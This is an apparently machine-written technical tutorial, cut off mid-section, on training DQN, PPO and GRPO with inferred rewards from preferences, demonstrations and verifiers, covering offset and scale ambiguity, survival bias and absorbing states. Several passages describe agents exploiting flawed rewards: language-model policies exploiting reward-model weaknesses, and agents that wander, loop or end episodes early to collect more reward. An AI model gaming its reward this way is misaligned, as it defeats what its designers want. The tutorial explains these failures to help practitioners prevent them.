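# Training PPO and DQN on inferred rewards that are sparse or ambiguous

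## How PPO and DQN use rewards, and what changes when the reward is inferred

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided only by a number called the reward, which measures how well it is doing. Two of the best-known algorithms are the deep Q-network (DQN), which researchers at DeepMind introduced in 2013 for Atari video games, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2017 for games and simulated robots and which later became a standard way of training language models. Both algorithms are designed to receive a correct reward after every step. A game score can provide that, but no such number exists for most of what people want from a robot or a chatbot. Somebody has to estimate the reward from other evidence, such as which of two answers a person preferred or how an expert did the task,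 and the result is called an inferred reward. The program never observes the true reward, which expresses what people actually want.

### Rewards and returns

The agent is the program that acts. At each step it is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. For example, a cleaning robot is in a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, with a charger beyond C. The robot can move left or right. It gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the charger, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other move.

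Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, here 0.9, so later rewards count for less. The return from a given step is the discounted sum of the rewards from that step on. A robot that starts in A and drives straight to the charger collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so its return from A is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. The return from B is 0.9, and from C it is 1. The agent's task is to maximise the return, so moving right in A is a good action even though it gives no immediate reward.

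### One DQN update

DQN learns a function Q(s, a), an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) trained a neural network to output these values from screen images in seven games. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q, but occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring.

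Each update works on a stored transition (s, a, r, s′), meaning state, action, reward and next state. The algorithm computes a target

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and y = r if the episode ended there. It then adjusts the network to shrink the squared error (y − Q(s, a))². Using the network's own estimate for s′ as part of the target is called bootstrapping.

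Suppose the robot moves right from B to C for a reward of 0, and the network values the two actions in C at 0.6 (right) and 0.2 (left). The target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the network values moving right in B at 0.3, the update raises that value towards 0.54. The reward of 1 affects this target only through Q(C, right), which earlier updates on the last move have raised. Bootstrapped targets spread the reward's effect back along the corridor one move at a time.

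Consecutive transitions are strongly correlated, so DQN stores past transitions in a replay buffer (the last million frames in the 2013 experiments) and trains on small random batches from it. Later versions add a target network, which *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) describes as a copy of the Q-network that supplies the values for s′. The algorithm updates this copy only periodically, so the targets stay fixed between updates.

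The reward therefore enters DQN in three places. The target includes it directly as r, with its original scale and zero point. The replay buffer stores it at the time of the action, and the algorithm may reuse it long afterwards. The target also includes it indirectly through max Q(s′, a′), which depends on the rewards used in all earlier updates. This maximum can bias the target even when every reward is correct. If all actions in s′ are equally good and the estimates have random errors, taking the maximum favours overestimates, so the target is too high on average. Double DQN, a common variant, reduces this bias by using one network to pick the action and another to evaluate it. Nagarajan and colleagues trained two Q-functions, each evaluating the other's choices. This reduced overestimation further, and the method beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games. An inferred reward adds its own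 errors to the estimates, and the maximum favours those that are too high.

Scores differ widely in size between games, so Mnih and colleagues trained the original DQN with every positive reward replaced by 1 and every negative one by −1. This let them use the same learning rate for every game, but they noted that the agent could no longer distinguish a large reward from a small one.

### One PPO update

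PPO directly trains a policy network that outputs a probability π(a | s) for each action. A second network, the critic, outputs V(s), a prediction of the return from state s. In the procedure from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), several copies of the agent run the current policy for a fixed number of steps. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each action and trains on that batch for several passes before collecting a new one.

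The advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. PPO usually estimates it by generalised advantage estimation, from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. The building block is the one-step surprise

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

and the estimate is a fading sum of these surprises:

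Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

with λ between 0 and 1. Let the critic value A, B and C at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and let the robot drive straight to the charger. The three surprises are 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.04, then 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.03, then 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. With λ = 0 the advantage of the first move is just 0.04, and the reward at the end has no direct influence on it. With λ = 1 it is 0.31, which is the actual return of 0.81 minus the critic's 0.5. With λ = 0.5 it is about 0.11. Setting λ to 1 gives an unbiased estimate however poor the critic is, but a noisy one, since everything that happens later in the episode goes into it. Lower values cut the noise and take on the critic's mistakes instead.

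The policy update uses the ratio of new to old probability for each action taken, ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ), and maximises the average of

min( ρₜ Âₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ )

where the clip function cuts the ratio off at the two limits and ε is typically 0.2. If the old policy moved right from A half the time and that move has a positive advantage, the objective stops growing once its probability reaches 0.6, so nothing in this update pushes it further. The minimum ensures that the clip only ever removes gains: a change that makes things worse still counts in full. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clip or penalty at all.

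The reward enters PPO through δ and through the critic, which is trained to match the returns. The clip limits the size of each update whether or not the advantage is correct, so many small updates can still move the policy far in the wrong direction. However, PPO discards its data after each batch, so an outdated reward persists only in what the critic has learned.

### Language models: the KL penalty and GRPO

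PPO carries over to language models with little change; *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the same clipped objective and the same advantage estimator as the standard description. The prompt plays the part of the state and the response that of the action. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the work behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, set up the task so that each episode was one prompt, one response and one score r(x, y) from a reward model, a network trained to output the inferred reward. Leaving aside an optional term that preserves what the model learned from ordinary text, the training maximised the average of

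r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

over prompts x and responses y drawn from the policy. Here π_ref is a reference model, usually the language model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, give the reason for the penalty: without it the policy may drift into responses that exploit weaknesses of the reward model. The coefficient β is an exchange rate between the reward model's units and distance from the reference, so doubling all the rewards halves the effective penalty.

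PPO implementations commonly subtract the penalty token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word) inside the reward, while the reward model's score arrives only at the last token. According to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), that arrangement makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token, and the critic is typically about as large as the language model itself. The paper's remedy was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the critic. The algorithm samples a group of G responses to the same prompt, scores them r₁ to r_G, and sets the advantage of response i to

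Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Every token of the response gets this same advantage. GRPO keeps the clipped objective but moves the KL term from the reward to the loss. With 64 responses per question and β = 0.04, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set.

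Standardising rewards within a group gives a correct response a larger advantage when correct responses are rarer. If one response in four is right and scores 1 while the rest score 0, the right one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If one in 64 is right, its advantage is about 7.9. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change the advantages. If half the responses score 0.50 and half score 0.51, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 1, so noise in the reward model can drive a full-sized update. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this dependence on the group's spread among the method's biases. If all the responses score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) dealt with that case by collecting samples with nonzero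 advantage in a buffer and updating the model only once the buffer was full.

### Where an inferred reward comes from

Pairwise comparisons are the most common source. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also call them equal or decline to compare. To turn the answers into rewards they used the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed for ranking competitors from the results of contests. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the estimated rewards over the two clips. The model's probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

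P(1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / ( exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) ) = σ(R₁ − R₂)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for each comparison is −log of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the sums are 2 and 1, the model gives clip 1 a probability of 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person did choose clip 1 and 1.31 if not. Sums of 7 and 6 would produce the same figures, because only the difference enters.

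For language models, people compare two responses to one prompt instead of two clips, and the reward model gives each response a single score instead of a sum of rewards. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which yields up to 36 pairs per prompt. Labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. They therefore predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have, but were still wrong on more than a quarter of the pairs. People can also compare single actions or single states. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, report that people find whole stretches of behaviour easier to judge, but that it is then difficult to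 work out which states and actions were responsible for the judgement.

Rewards can also be inferred from demonstrations. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's state–action pairs from the agent's. Its output D(s, a) is the probability that a pair came from the expert. (Code bases differ on this convention, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) warns that the original formulation labelled the classes the other way round.) The agent's reward is an increasing function of D, and training alternates between the discriminator and the agent. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) gives −ln(1 − D) as an example, while *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints* (2021) uses ln D − ln(1 − D). For a pair with D = 0.2, which looks unlike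 the expert, the first formula gives +0.22 and the second −1.39. Neither value is meant to be the true reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) explains that GAIL aims to make the agent visit the same states as the expert, not to recover the expert's goal. The reward also depends on the agent's current behaviour. Once the imitation is perfect, D is 0.5 everywhere and the reward no longer distinguishes one action from another.

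People can also rate behaviour directly, say from 1 to 5. The obvious shortcut is to feed the rating to the algorithm as the reward, which assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is worth as much as the step from 4 to 5. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, avoid that assumption. In their model a person forms a noisy impression of the total reward R of an episode and reports the band it falls into, so that

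P(rating k) = σ(cₖ − R) − σ(cₖ₋₁ − R)

where the c's are the boundaries between the bands and need not be evenly spaced. A rating then carries information about order and none about absolute size.

Finally, a program can do the judging. *Beyond Human Preferences* (2024) used a language model to choose the better trajectory in each pair, then trained a reward model on those choices by the same Bradley–Terry method. Mathematics and code tasks commonly use a verifier, which marks a response right or wrong by comparing its final answer with a stored one or by running tests. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes GRPO as working with both these rule-based rewards and learned scores. A verifier's 1 or 0 is also an inferred reward, even though it looks much like a game score. People want a correct solution, but a verifier can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format or accept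 a right answer that rests on faulty reasoning. Facial expressions, brain signals and clicks can also serve as evidence of what people want, but they are easier to misread.

### Ambiguous, sparse and missing rewards

One kind of ambiguity arises when several reward functions fit the evidence equally well. A demonstration in which the robot drives from A to the charger fits both a reward for reaching the charger and a reward for every move to the right. A demonstration with the charger at the left end would distinguish the two, but more demonstrations with the charger in the same place would not. Every kind of feedback leaves some ambiguity like this. For instance, Baur and colleagues point out that when a supervisor stops a robot, the agent learns that its behaviour was unacceptable but not what would have been better.

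In other cases, the same signal can mean success or failure. A user who closes a chat after one answer may have got what they needed or may have given up. The designer may know what the user values but not which outcome occurred. Resolving this requires better information about the individual event, such as what the user did next.

A sparse reward is different from a missing one. The corridor reward is sparse because the robot observes 0, 0 and 1, and the zeros are true measurements. Suppose instead that the owner signals success by pressing a button but is out of the room half the time. When the owner is out, the reward for reaching the charger is missing. If the software records "no press" as 0, DQN will average ones and zeros, and its value for the final move will settle near 0.5 even though the move always succeeds. If the software leaves out of training the arrivals that the owner didn't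 see, the value will settle at 1.

### Eight assumptions about the reward

DQN, PPO and GRPO use the same formulas whether the reward is true or inferred, which is much of the appeal of inferred rewards. Christiano and colleagues noted that once a reward model supplies the rewards, any suitable reinforcement learning algorithm can be trained on them. But they cautioned that the reward model keeps changing as comparisons come in, so they preferred policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, and used A2C and TRPO in their experiments. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, repeats the caution about changing rewards. Inferred rewards can also differ in other ways from what the algorithms assume.

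| Assumption about the reward | Where DQN depends on it | Where PPO depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| It has a meaningful scale and zero point | The target adds r directly to γ max Q | δ adds r to critic values, and β weighs r against the KL penalty; GRPO removes scale and offset within each group |
| It measures immediate reward | The target adds the value of the next state, so any future benefit already inside r counts twice | δ and the sum over later steps add future value in the same way |
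| It is a fixed function | The replay buffer keeps old values of r, unless relabelling recomputes them | The critic has learned from earlier versions of the reward |
| It is correct on average | Q converges on the average target, including any consistent error, and the maximum favours upward errors | Random errors average out over a large batch, but consistent ones tilt every advantage |
| It is seen at every step | Without r there is no target for that transition | Without r there is no δ, which leaves a gap in the advantages of earlier steps too |
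| It belongs to the action just taken | The buffer stores r with one particular state and action | A late r reaches earlier actions only through the critic and the fading weights (γλ)ᵏ |
| It varies enough to learn from | If every r is 0, all values drift to 0 and the choice of action is arbitrary | Advantages shrink towards 0; in GRPO they are exactly 0 when a group's scores are equal |
| It stays accurate on the behaviour that training produces | The agent seeks out the actions with the highest Q, including those whose reward is too high by mistake | Each update makes high-scoring actions more likely, right or wrong, which opens the way to overoptimisation |

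## Unknown scale and offset, and their effect when episodes can end early

Comparisons between equally long clips depend only on the difference between the two sums of rewards, so however many you collect, you can't use them to detect that a reward model's outputs are all 5 too high. The extra 5 is harmless in a task that always lasts the same number of steps, but it can make the agent avoid the goal in a task that can end early.

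### What unlimited data leaves undetermined

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out how far each kind of evidence determines the reward function, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of how people produce it. It groups together all the reward functions that would generate exactly the same data, since a learning algorithm could end up with any of them. This ambiguity is harmless if every function in the group leads to the same result in use, such as the same optimal policy. The table gives the paper's main results, plus one on equally long clips from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022). In the table, "noisy" means that people err more often when two options are close, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

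| Evidence | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | None, except for transitions that can never happen |
| Noisy comparisons of equally long clips | A constant added to every step |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping (explained below) with the same potential in every starting state |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | Multiplication by a positive number, and in some tasks other changes that keep the order |
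| Demonstrations by an expert who makes costly mistakes less often | Shaping, and moving reward between the chance outcomes of one action |
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

Human error makes comparisons more informative. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action gives 0, while a risky one gives a prize or a loss of 10 with equal probability. A person who never errs prefers the prize to 0 and 0 to the loss, whether the prize is worth 9 or 11. But the risky action is better on average only if the prize is worth more than 10, so these preferences don't determine which action is better. When people do err, how often they err indicates the size of the gap in reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, choosing the better clip 73% of the time implies a gap of 1, and choosing it 95% of the time implies a gap of about 2.9.

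This determines the scale only if the model assumes the right amount of noise. Careless labellers produce a reward model with smaller outputs than careful labellers do, even if they all want the same thing. Skalse and colleagues take the noise level as known, so the scale is recoverable in their theorems. In practice nobody knows the noise level, so it's safer to treat the scale as arbitrary.

Demonstrations leave a further ambiguity in the reward, which appears when the environment changes. Suppose the robot's wheels slip on half of its moves to the right. A reward of 0 for every move to the right has the same average as a reward of +5 for a clean move and −5 for a slip. Both produce the same Q-values, so the demonstrations fit both. On a dry floor, where the wheels never slip, the second reward gives +5 for every move to the right. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever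 an action's outcome probabilities have changed, its average learned reward can take any value. The proof requires a reward that depends on the next state as well as the current state and action.

### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping adds a term to the reward at each step:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any function of the state, provided that it is 0 in terminal states. In the discounted sum of shaping rewards over a path from s₀ to sₙ, the intermediate potentials cancel, which leaves γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the path ends in a terminal state, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence its starting state, so this term shifts every policy's return from s₀ by the same amount without changing their ranking.

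In the three-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, let A, B and C have potentials of 0, 1 and 2. The rewards for driving straight to the charger change from 0, 0 and 1 to 0.9, 0.8 and −1. The return from A is 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.81 = 0.81, the same as before. A robot that turns back once at B gets a return of 0.66 under either set of rewards. The move onto the charger now has a negative reward, but it's still the best move in C, because its value is −1 and going left has a value of −1.19. Inspecting a learned reward step by step can therefore make a harmless reward look wrong.

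Shaping lowers every Q-value in a state by Φ(s), so DQN's ranking of the actions there doesn't change. It lowers V(s) by the same amount, so the true advantages that PPO estimates don't change either. The estimates can differ until the networks have adjusted to the new values.

In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of potential-based shaping, in which every state has a potential of −c/(1 − γ). If the task can end, the terminal state must have a potential of 0, so shaping adds c/(1 − γ) to the last reward instead of c. This equals the discounted sum of receiving c forever. An ordinary offset adds only c at the last step, so finishing early lowers the agent's return if c is positive and raises it if c is negative.

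### The effect of scale on training

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number k multiplies all returns by k and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Multiplying DQN's Q-values by k doesn't change its greedy action either, but the scale does affect training. If the rewards and the network's values are all ten times larger, the errors y − Q are ten times larger and the squared loss is a hundred times larger. The gradient at the network's output is also ten times larger, so a learning rate that worked with one reward model can be far too high for another.

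Most PPO implementations standardise the advantages in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This removes k from the policy update. The critic still has to predict returns that are k times larger, and if it shares layers with the policy, its gradients can outweigh the policy's in those layers.

For language models, the scale also changes which policy is best, because the KL penalty doesn't grow with the reward. The best policy is proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ), so multiplying the reward by k has the same effect as dividing β by k. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, with scores 1 apart. With β = 1, the best policy chooses the better response 73% of the time, and doubling the rewards raises this to 88%. A value of β tuned for one reward model may therefore not suit another with a different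 scale.

GRPO divides scores by the standard deviation of their group, which removes the unknown scale k but introduces a different multiplier for every prompt. If the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.01, GRPO multiplies them by 100 relative to the penalty. The penalty therefore restrains the model least on prompts where the reward model gives the responses nearly equal scores.

### Offsets between prompts

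Comparisons between responses to the same prompt leave a separate offset b(x) undetermined for each prompt, because r(x, y) + b(x) predicts the same choices as r(x, y). A response that scores 2 on one prompt therefore isn't necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. GRPO removes the offset exactly by subtracting the group's mean score, which contains b(x). PPO subtracts the critic's estimate of the typical score for each prompt, which also includes the offset. If the critic gets b(x) wrong, PPO pushes all responses to that prompt up or all of them down. These pushes cancel out over many samples, because the probabilities have to sum to 1, but they add noise to each batch.

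The offset can't change the length of responses as long as each response gets exactly one undiscounted score. If the reward model scored every token, the offset could affect length. For example, an offset of +0.01 per token would add 3 points for 300 superfluous tokens.

### Offsets when the agent can end the episode

Suppose that a goal worth 1 is five steps away, an episode lasts at most 100 steps and γ = 0.99. With the correct reward, going straight to the goal returns 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96 and wandering around returns 0. Now let the reward model add 0.1 to every step. The returns become

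- straight to the goal: 0.96 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.99⁵)/0.01 ≈ 1.45
- wandering for 100 steps: 0.1 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)/0.01 ≈ 6.34

The best plan is to wander and enter the goal only on the last step, step 100, for a return of about 6.71. Even a much smaller offset makes wandering better than going straight to the goal, as long as it is above about 0.016.

Negative offsets cause the opposite problem. With an offset of −0.3 per step, going to the goal returns about −0.51. If the agent can end the episode immediately by driving into a ditch, that returns −0.3, so the agent does better by driving into the ditch.

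Neither algorithm corrects this by itself. With the offset of +0.1, DQN should learn that in the cell next to the goal with 96 steps left, moving into the goal is worth 1.1, while wandering and entering the goal only on the last step is worth about 6.6. In PPO, if the current policy never enters the goal and the critic correctly predicts its return of about 6.2, moving into the goal from the same cell has an advantage of about −5.1. Standardising the advantages shifts and rescales them all together, so the ranking of the actions stays wrong.

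Knox and colleagues found the same failure with comparisons made by real people. Their subjects judged pairs of three-step clips from a delivery game on a grid. An episode ends with +50 at the destination or −50 at a sheep, and most moves give −1 or −2. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 1, the policy for the learned reward scored −12.7 when the data contained no clips in which the episode ended partway through the clip. With such clips, even a tenth of the 1,812 comparisons was enough for a near-optimal policy. The experiment used value iteration, which computes a nearly optimal policy for a given reward, so the failure came from the learned reward, not from the agent's training.

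Clips that end early help determine the offset because the experiment filled their remaining steps with an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where the reward is fixed at 0. If one clip ends after a single step and the other runs for all three, an offset c adds c to the first sum and 3c to the second, so it no longer cancels when the two are compared. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) recommends the same zero-reward transitions for tasks of varying length. However, fixing the reward at 0 assumes that people see the time after the end as worth nothing. If finishing early frees the robot for other useful work, they may see that time as worth more.

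### Survival and termination bias in imitation

In adversarial imitation, the designer chooses the formula that turns the discriminator's output D into a reward, and this choice determines the reward's sign. The formula −ln(1 − D) is always positive, so every additional step adds reward and the agent is encouraged to prolong the episode (survival bias). The formula ln D is always negative, which encourages the agent to end the episode quickly (termination bias).

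*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates survival bias with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent does the same but returns once from state 2 to state 1 on the way. An ideal discriminator compares how often each move occurs in the two sets of behaviour. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half the moves in both, so D = 1/2 and the reward is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the agent's, so D = 2/3 and the reward is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The expert never makes the move back, so the reward for that move is 0. With γ = 0.99, the return is 1.78 for the expert's path and 2.44 for the detour. The detour has the higher return even though the discriminator identifies the wrong move perfectly.

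In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara generalise this. They consider a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of R for each expert action and 0 for any other. An agent that alternates forever between right and wrong actions just before the goal gets a higher return than the expert whenever γ is above about 0.62, and in practice γ is nearly always higher. If wrong actions earn −R instead of 0, the loop never gets a higher return than the expert.

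The bias can also make an imitation method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, which gave the agent a constant positive reward and no information from the demonstrations. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than directly copying the expert's actions. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) warns that a constant reward can beat either one-sided formula on some tasks. Training once with a constant reward of the same sign as the inferred reward is therefore a useful control for new results when episodes can end early.

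### Learning a reward for the absorbing state

The biases arise because standard code treats everything after the end as worth 0, while the learned rewards before the end have an arbitrary zero point. Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) learns the reward after the end as well. It extends each finished episode with a transition into an absorbing state, marked by an additional input to the discriminator, and does so for both the expert and the agent. The discriminator can then assign that state a reward r(s_abs) like any other, and the return from the final step T becomes

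R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(s_abs) + γ² r(s_abs) + … = r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(s_abs)/(1 − γ)

If all rewards have the same offset c, the absorbing state has it too, and the sum provides exactly the final reward that the shaping formula requires. Kostrikov and colleagues let the algorithm learn the absorbing state's value by bootstrapping, because using the closed formula made training much less stable. *LS-IQ* (2023), which describes an imitation method that learns Q-values directly, uses a closed formula for this value instead and shows that it leads to the same Q-function in theory.

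DAC trains its agent with TD3, an algorithm that learns Q-values from a replay buffer as DQN does but handles continuous actions. Kostrikov and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. They recorded 600 demonstrations from people wearing virtual-reality headsets. With −ln(1 − D) and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely, whereas DAC quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators. DAC also needed about a tenth as many steps in the environment as earlier methods, mainly because it reuses stored data rather than because it removes the bias.

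Jena and colleagues ran the comparison with PPO in small grid worlds. Two of them, Empty and DoorKey, end only when the agent reaches the goal. The others can also end in failure. GoToDoor ends when the agent opens any of four doors, but only the red one counts as success. RedBlueDoors ends when the agent opens the blue door, which counts as success only if it opened the red one first. DistShift ends when the agent reaches the goal or lava. The figures are the proportion of 60 test episodes, 20 for each of three training runs, in which the agent completed the task.

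| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D), always positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ln 0.5, constant and negative | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| ln D, always negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| DAC, with PPO instead of TD3 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| ln D − ln(1 − D), either sign | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

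With the positive reward, agents ran every environment to its time limit. With the constant negative reward, they solved Empty without help from the expert. DAC did little better on GoToDoor than opening a door at random. Jena and colleagues attribute this to its single absorbing state, which gives the agent the same reward whether it opens the right door or a wrong one. The reward that can take either sign did best, but it beat ln D on GoToDoor by only about two episodes in 60, and there were only three training runs.

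Kostrikov and colleagues warn that the two-signed reward fails in tasks that reward survival for its own sake, which none of these grid worlds does. Early in training the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy behaviour, so nearly every step gets a negative reward and the agent learns to end the episode. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* tested both remedies together. Without the absorbing state, the positive reward did much better than the others in tasks of variable length, apparently because of its bias. With the absorbing state, that advantage vanished, and the two-signed reward performed best in every environment where the demonstrations came from trained agents. The combination is a sensible default except when episodes can end in either success or failure. In that case, the absorbing state should at least record which occurred.

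### Normalising, clipping and fixed-length episodes

The most common remedy is to normalise the reward model's output to a mean of 0 and a constant standard deviation. Christiano and colleagues did this because comparisons leave the zero point undetermined. They chose a standard deviation of 1 for simulated robots and 0.05 for Atari games, to keep the learning settings that worked with the real scores. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) also used 0.05. Normalising makes the scale predictable, but it discards the size of the rewards, which matters when they are weighed against a KL penalty or another reward. It also replaces one arbitrary zero point with another. Suppose a walking robot's true reward is about 1 for each step it stays upright. After centring, the average step is worth 0 and worse steps are negative, so a robot in a poor position may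 earn more by falling and ending the episode.

Clipping limits the damage from extreme outputs. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* found that it significantly helped one imitation reward, FAIRL. But clipping discards all differences beyond the limit, and it depends on a zero point that comparisons don't supply. The original DQN replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, which would turn learned rewards of 0.2 and 0.9 into 1 and 1. Subtracting 0.5 from every learned reward would fit comparisons of equally long segments equally well, but these two rewards would become −0.3 and 0.4, which clip to −1 and 1. Clipping should therefore come after a deliberate choice of zero point, with limits wide enough to preserve the differences that matter.

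Fixed-length episodes remove the effect of a constant offset. If every episode in the earlier example lasts 100 steps and the agent waits at the goal after arriving, the offset adds 6.34 to both plans, so the agent's choice depends only on the goal's 0.96. Christiano and colleagues did this for another reason. When an episode ends because the robot falls, the agent can learn something about the task from the ending even if it sees no reward. They replaced such endings with a penalty that the reward model had to learn, and in Atari games they hid the ends of episodes from the agent. The agent then loses this information and spends time on steps after the task is over. The reward model also has to score those steps correctly. If it scores waiting at the goal lower than wandering nearby, the agent will again have a reason to stay away. Knox and colleagues add that researchers who impose a fixed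 length seldom explain what they assume about optimal behaviour, and advise them to do so.

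## Feedback that measures an advantage or a value instead of a reward

Suppose a person watches the cleaning robot drive from B to C and says "good". The true reward for the move is 0 because the robot hasn't reached the charger yet, but the person approves because the move brings it closer. If DQN stores this approval as a reward of 1, its target also adds γ max Q for cell C, so the benefit of getting closer counts twice. PPO also counts it twice when it adds up the approval for later moves. People may judge how promising a situation is (a value) or how an action compares with the alternatives (an advantage). Treating an exact advantage as a reward does no harm, but treating a value as a reward can lead to the worst possible policy.

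### Partial return and regret

The reward models described so far assume that people compare the sum of the rewards within each clip, which Knox and colleagues call the partial return. In a version of the corridor where every move has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, the return under the best policy, V*, is −3 from A, −2 from B and −1 from C. The partial-return model predicts that people comparing a move from B to C with a move from B to A will choose each one half the time, because both have the same reward. Most people would presumably prefer the move to C, which is towards the charger.

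Knox and colleagues proposed that people compare regret instead, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions:

regret(clip) = Σ ( V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) ) = −Σ A*(sₜ, aₜ)

P(1 preferred) = σ( regret₂ − regret₁ )

Here Q* is the return from taking an action and acting optimally afterwards, and A* = Q* − V* is the optimal advantage. Moving right in B has a regret of 0. Moving left has a regret of 2, since it uses one move and leaves the robot three moves from the charger instead of two. The model predicts that people will prefer moving right 88% of the time.

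Luck also affects comparisons differently under the two models. In the earlier choice between a safe action and a gamble, error-free comparisons of partial return couldn't reveal which was better on average. Someone who compares regret prefers the gamble whenever it is the better decision, even in a clip where it loses. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited regret comparisons always determine which policies are optimal, even if people make no errors and the discount factor is unknown. But the person has to recognise optimal behaviour, which is harder in an unfamiliar task. People can also judge by outcomes instead of regret, and Knox and colleagues suspect that instructions and interface design influence which they use.

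In their delivery game, the regret model predicted 50 people's choices better than the partial return model did, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.57 against 0.62. Guessing would give 0.69. These losses correspond to giving the actual choice a typical probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, so neither model predicted individual choices well. The regret model also produced a near-optimal policy more often with about 18 to 90 comparisons, but with 180 or more both models always did.

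### An exact advantage used as a reward

If people's preferences are based on regret but the reward model is trained as if they were based on partial return, the function it learns as the reward r is the optimal advantage A*. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* analyses what happens when an algorithm then maximises the sum of this function.

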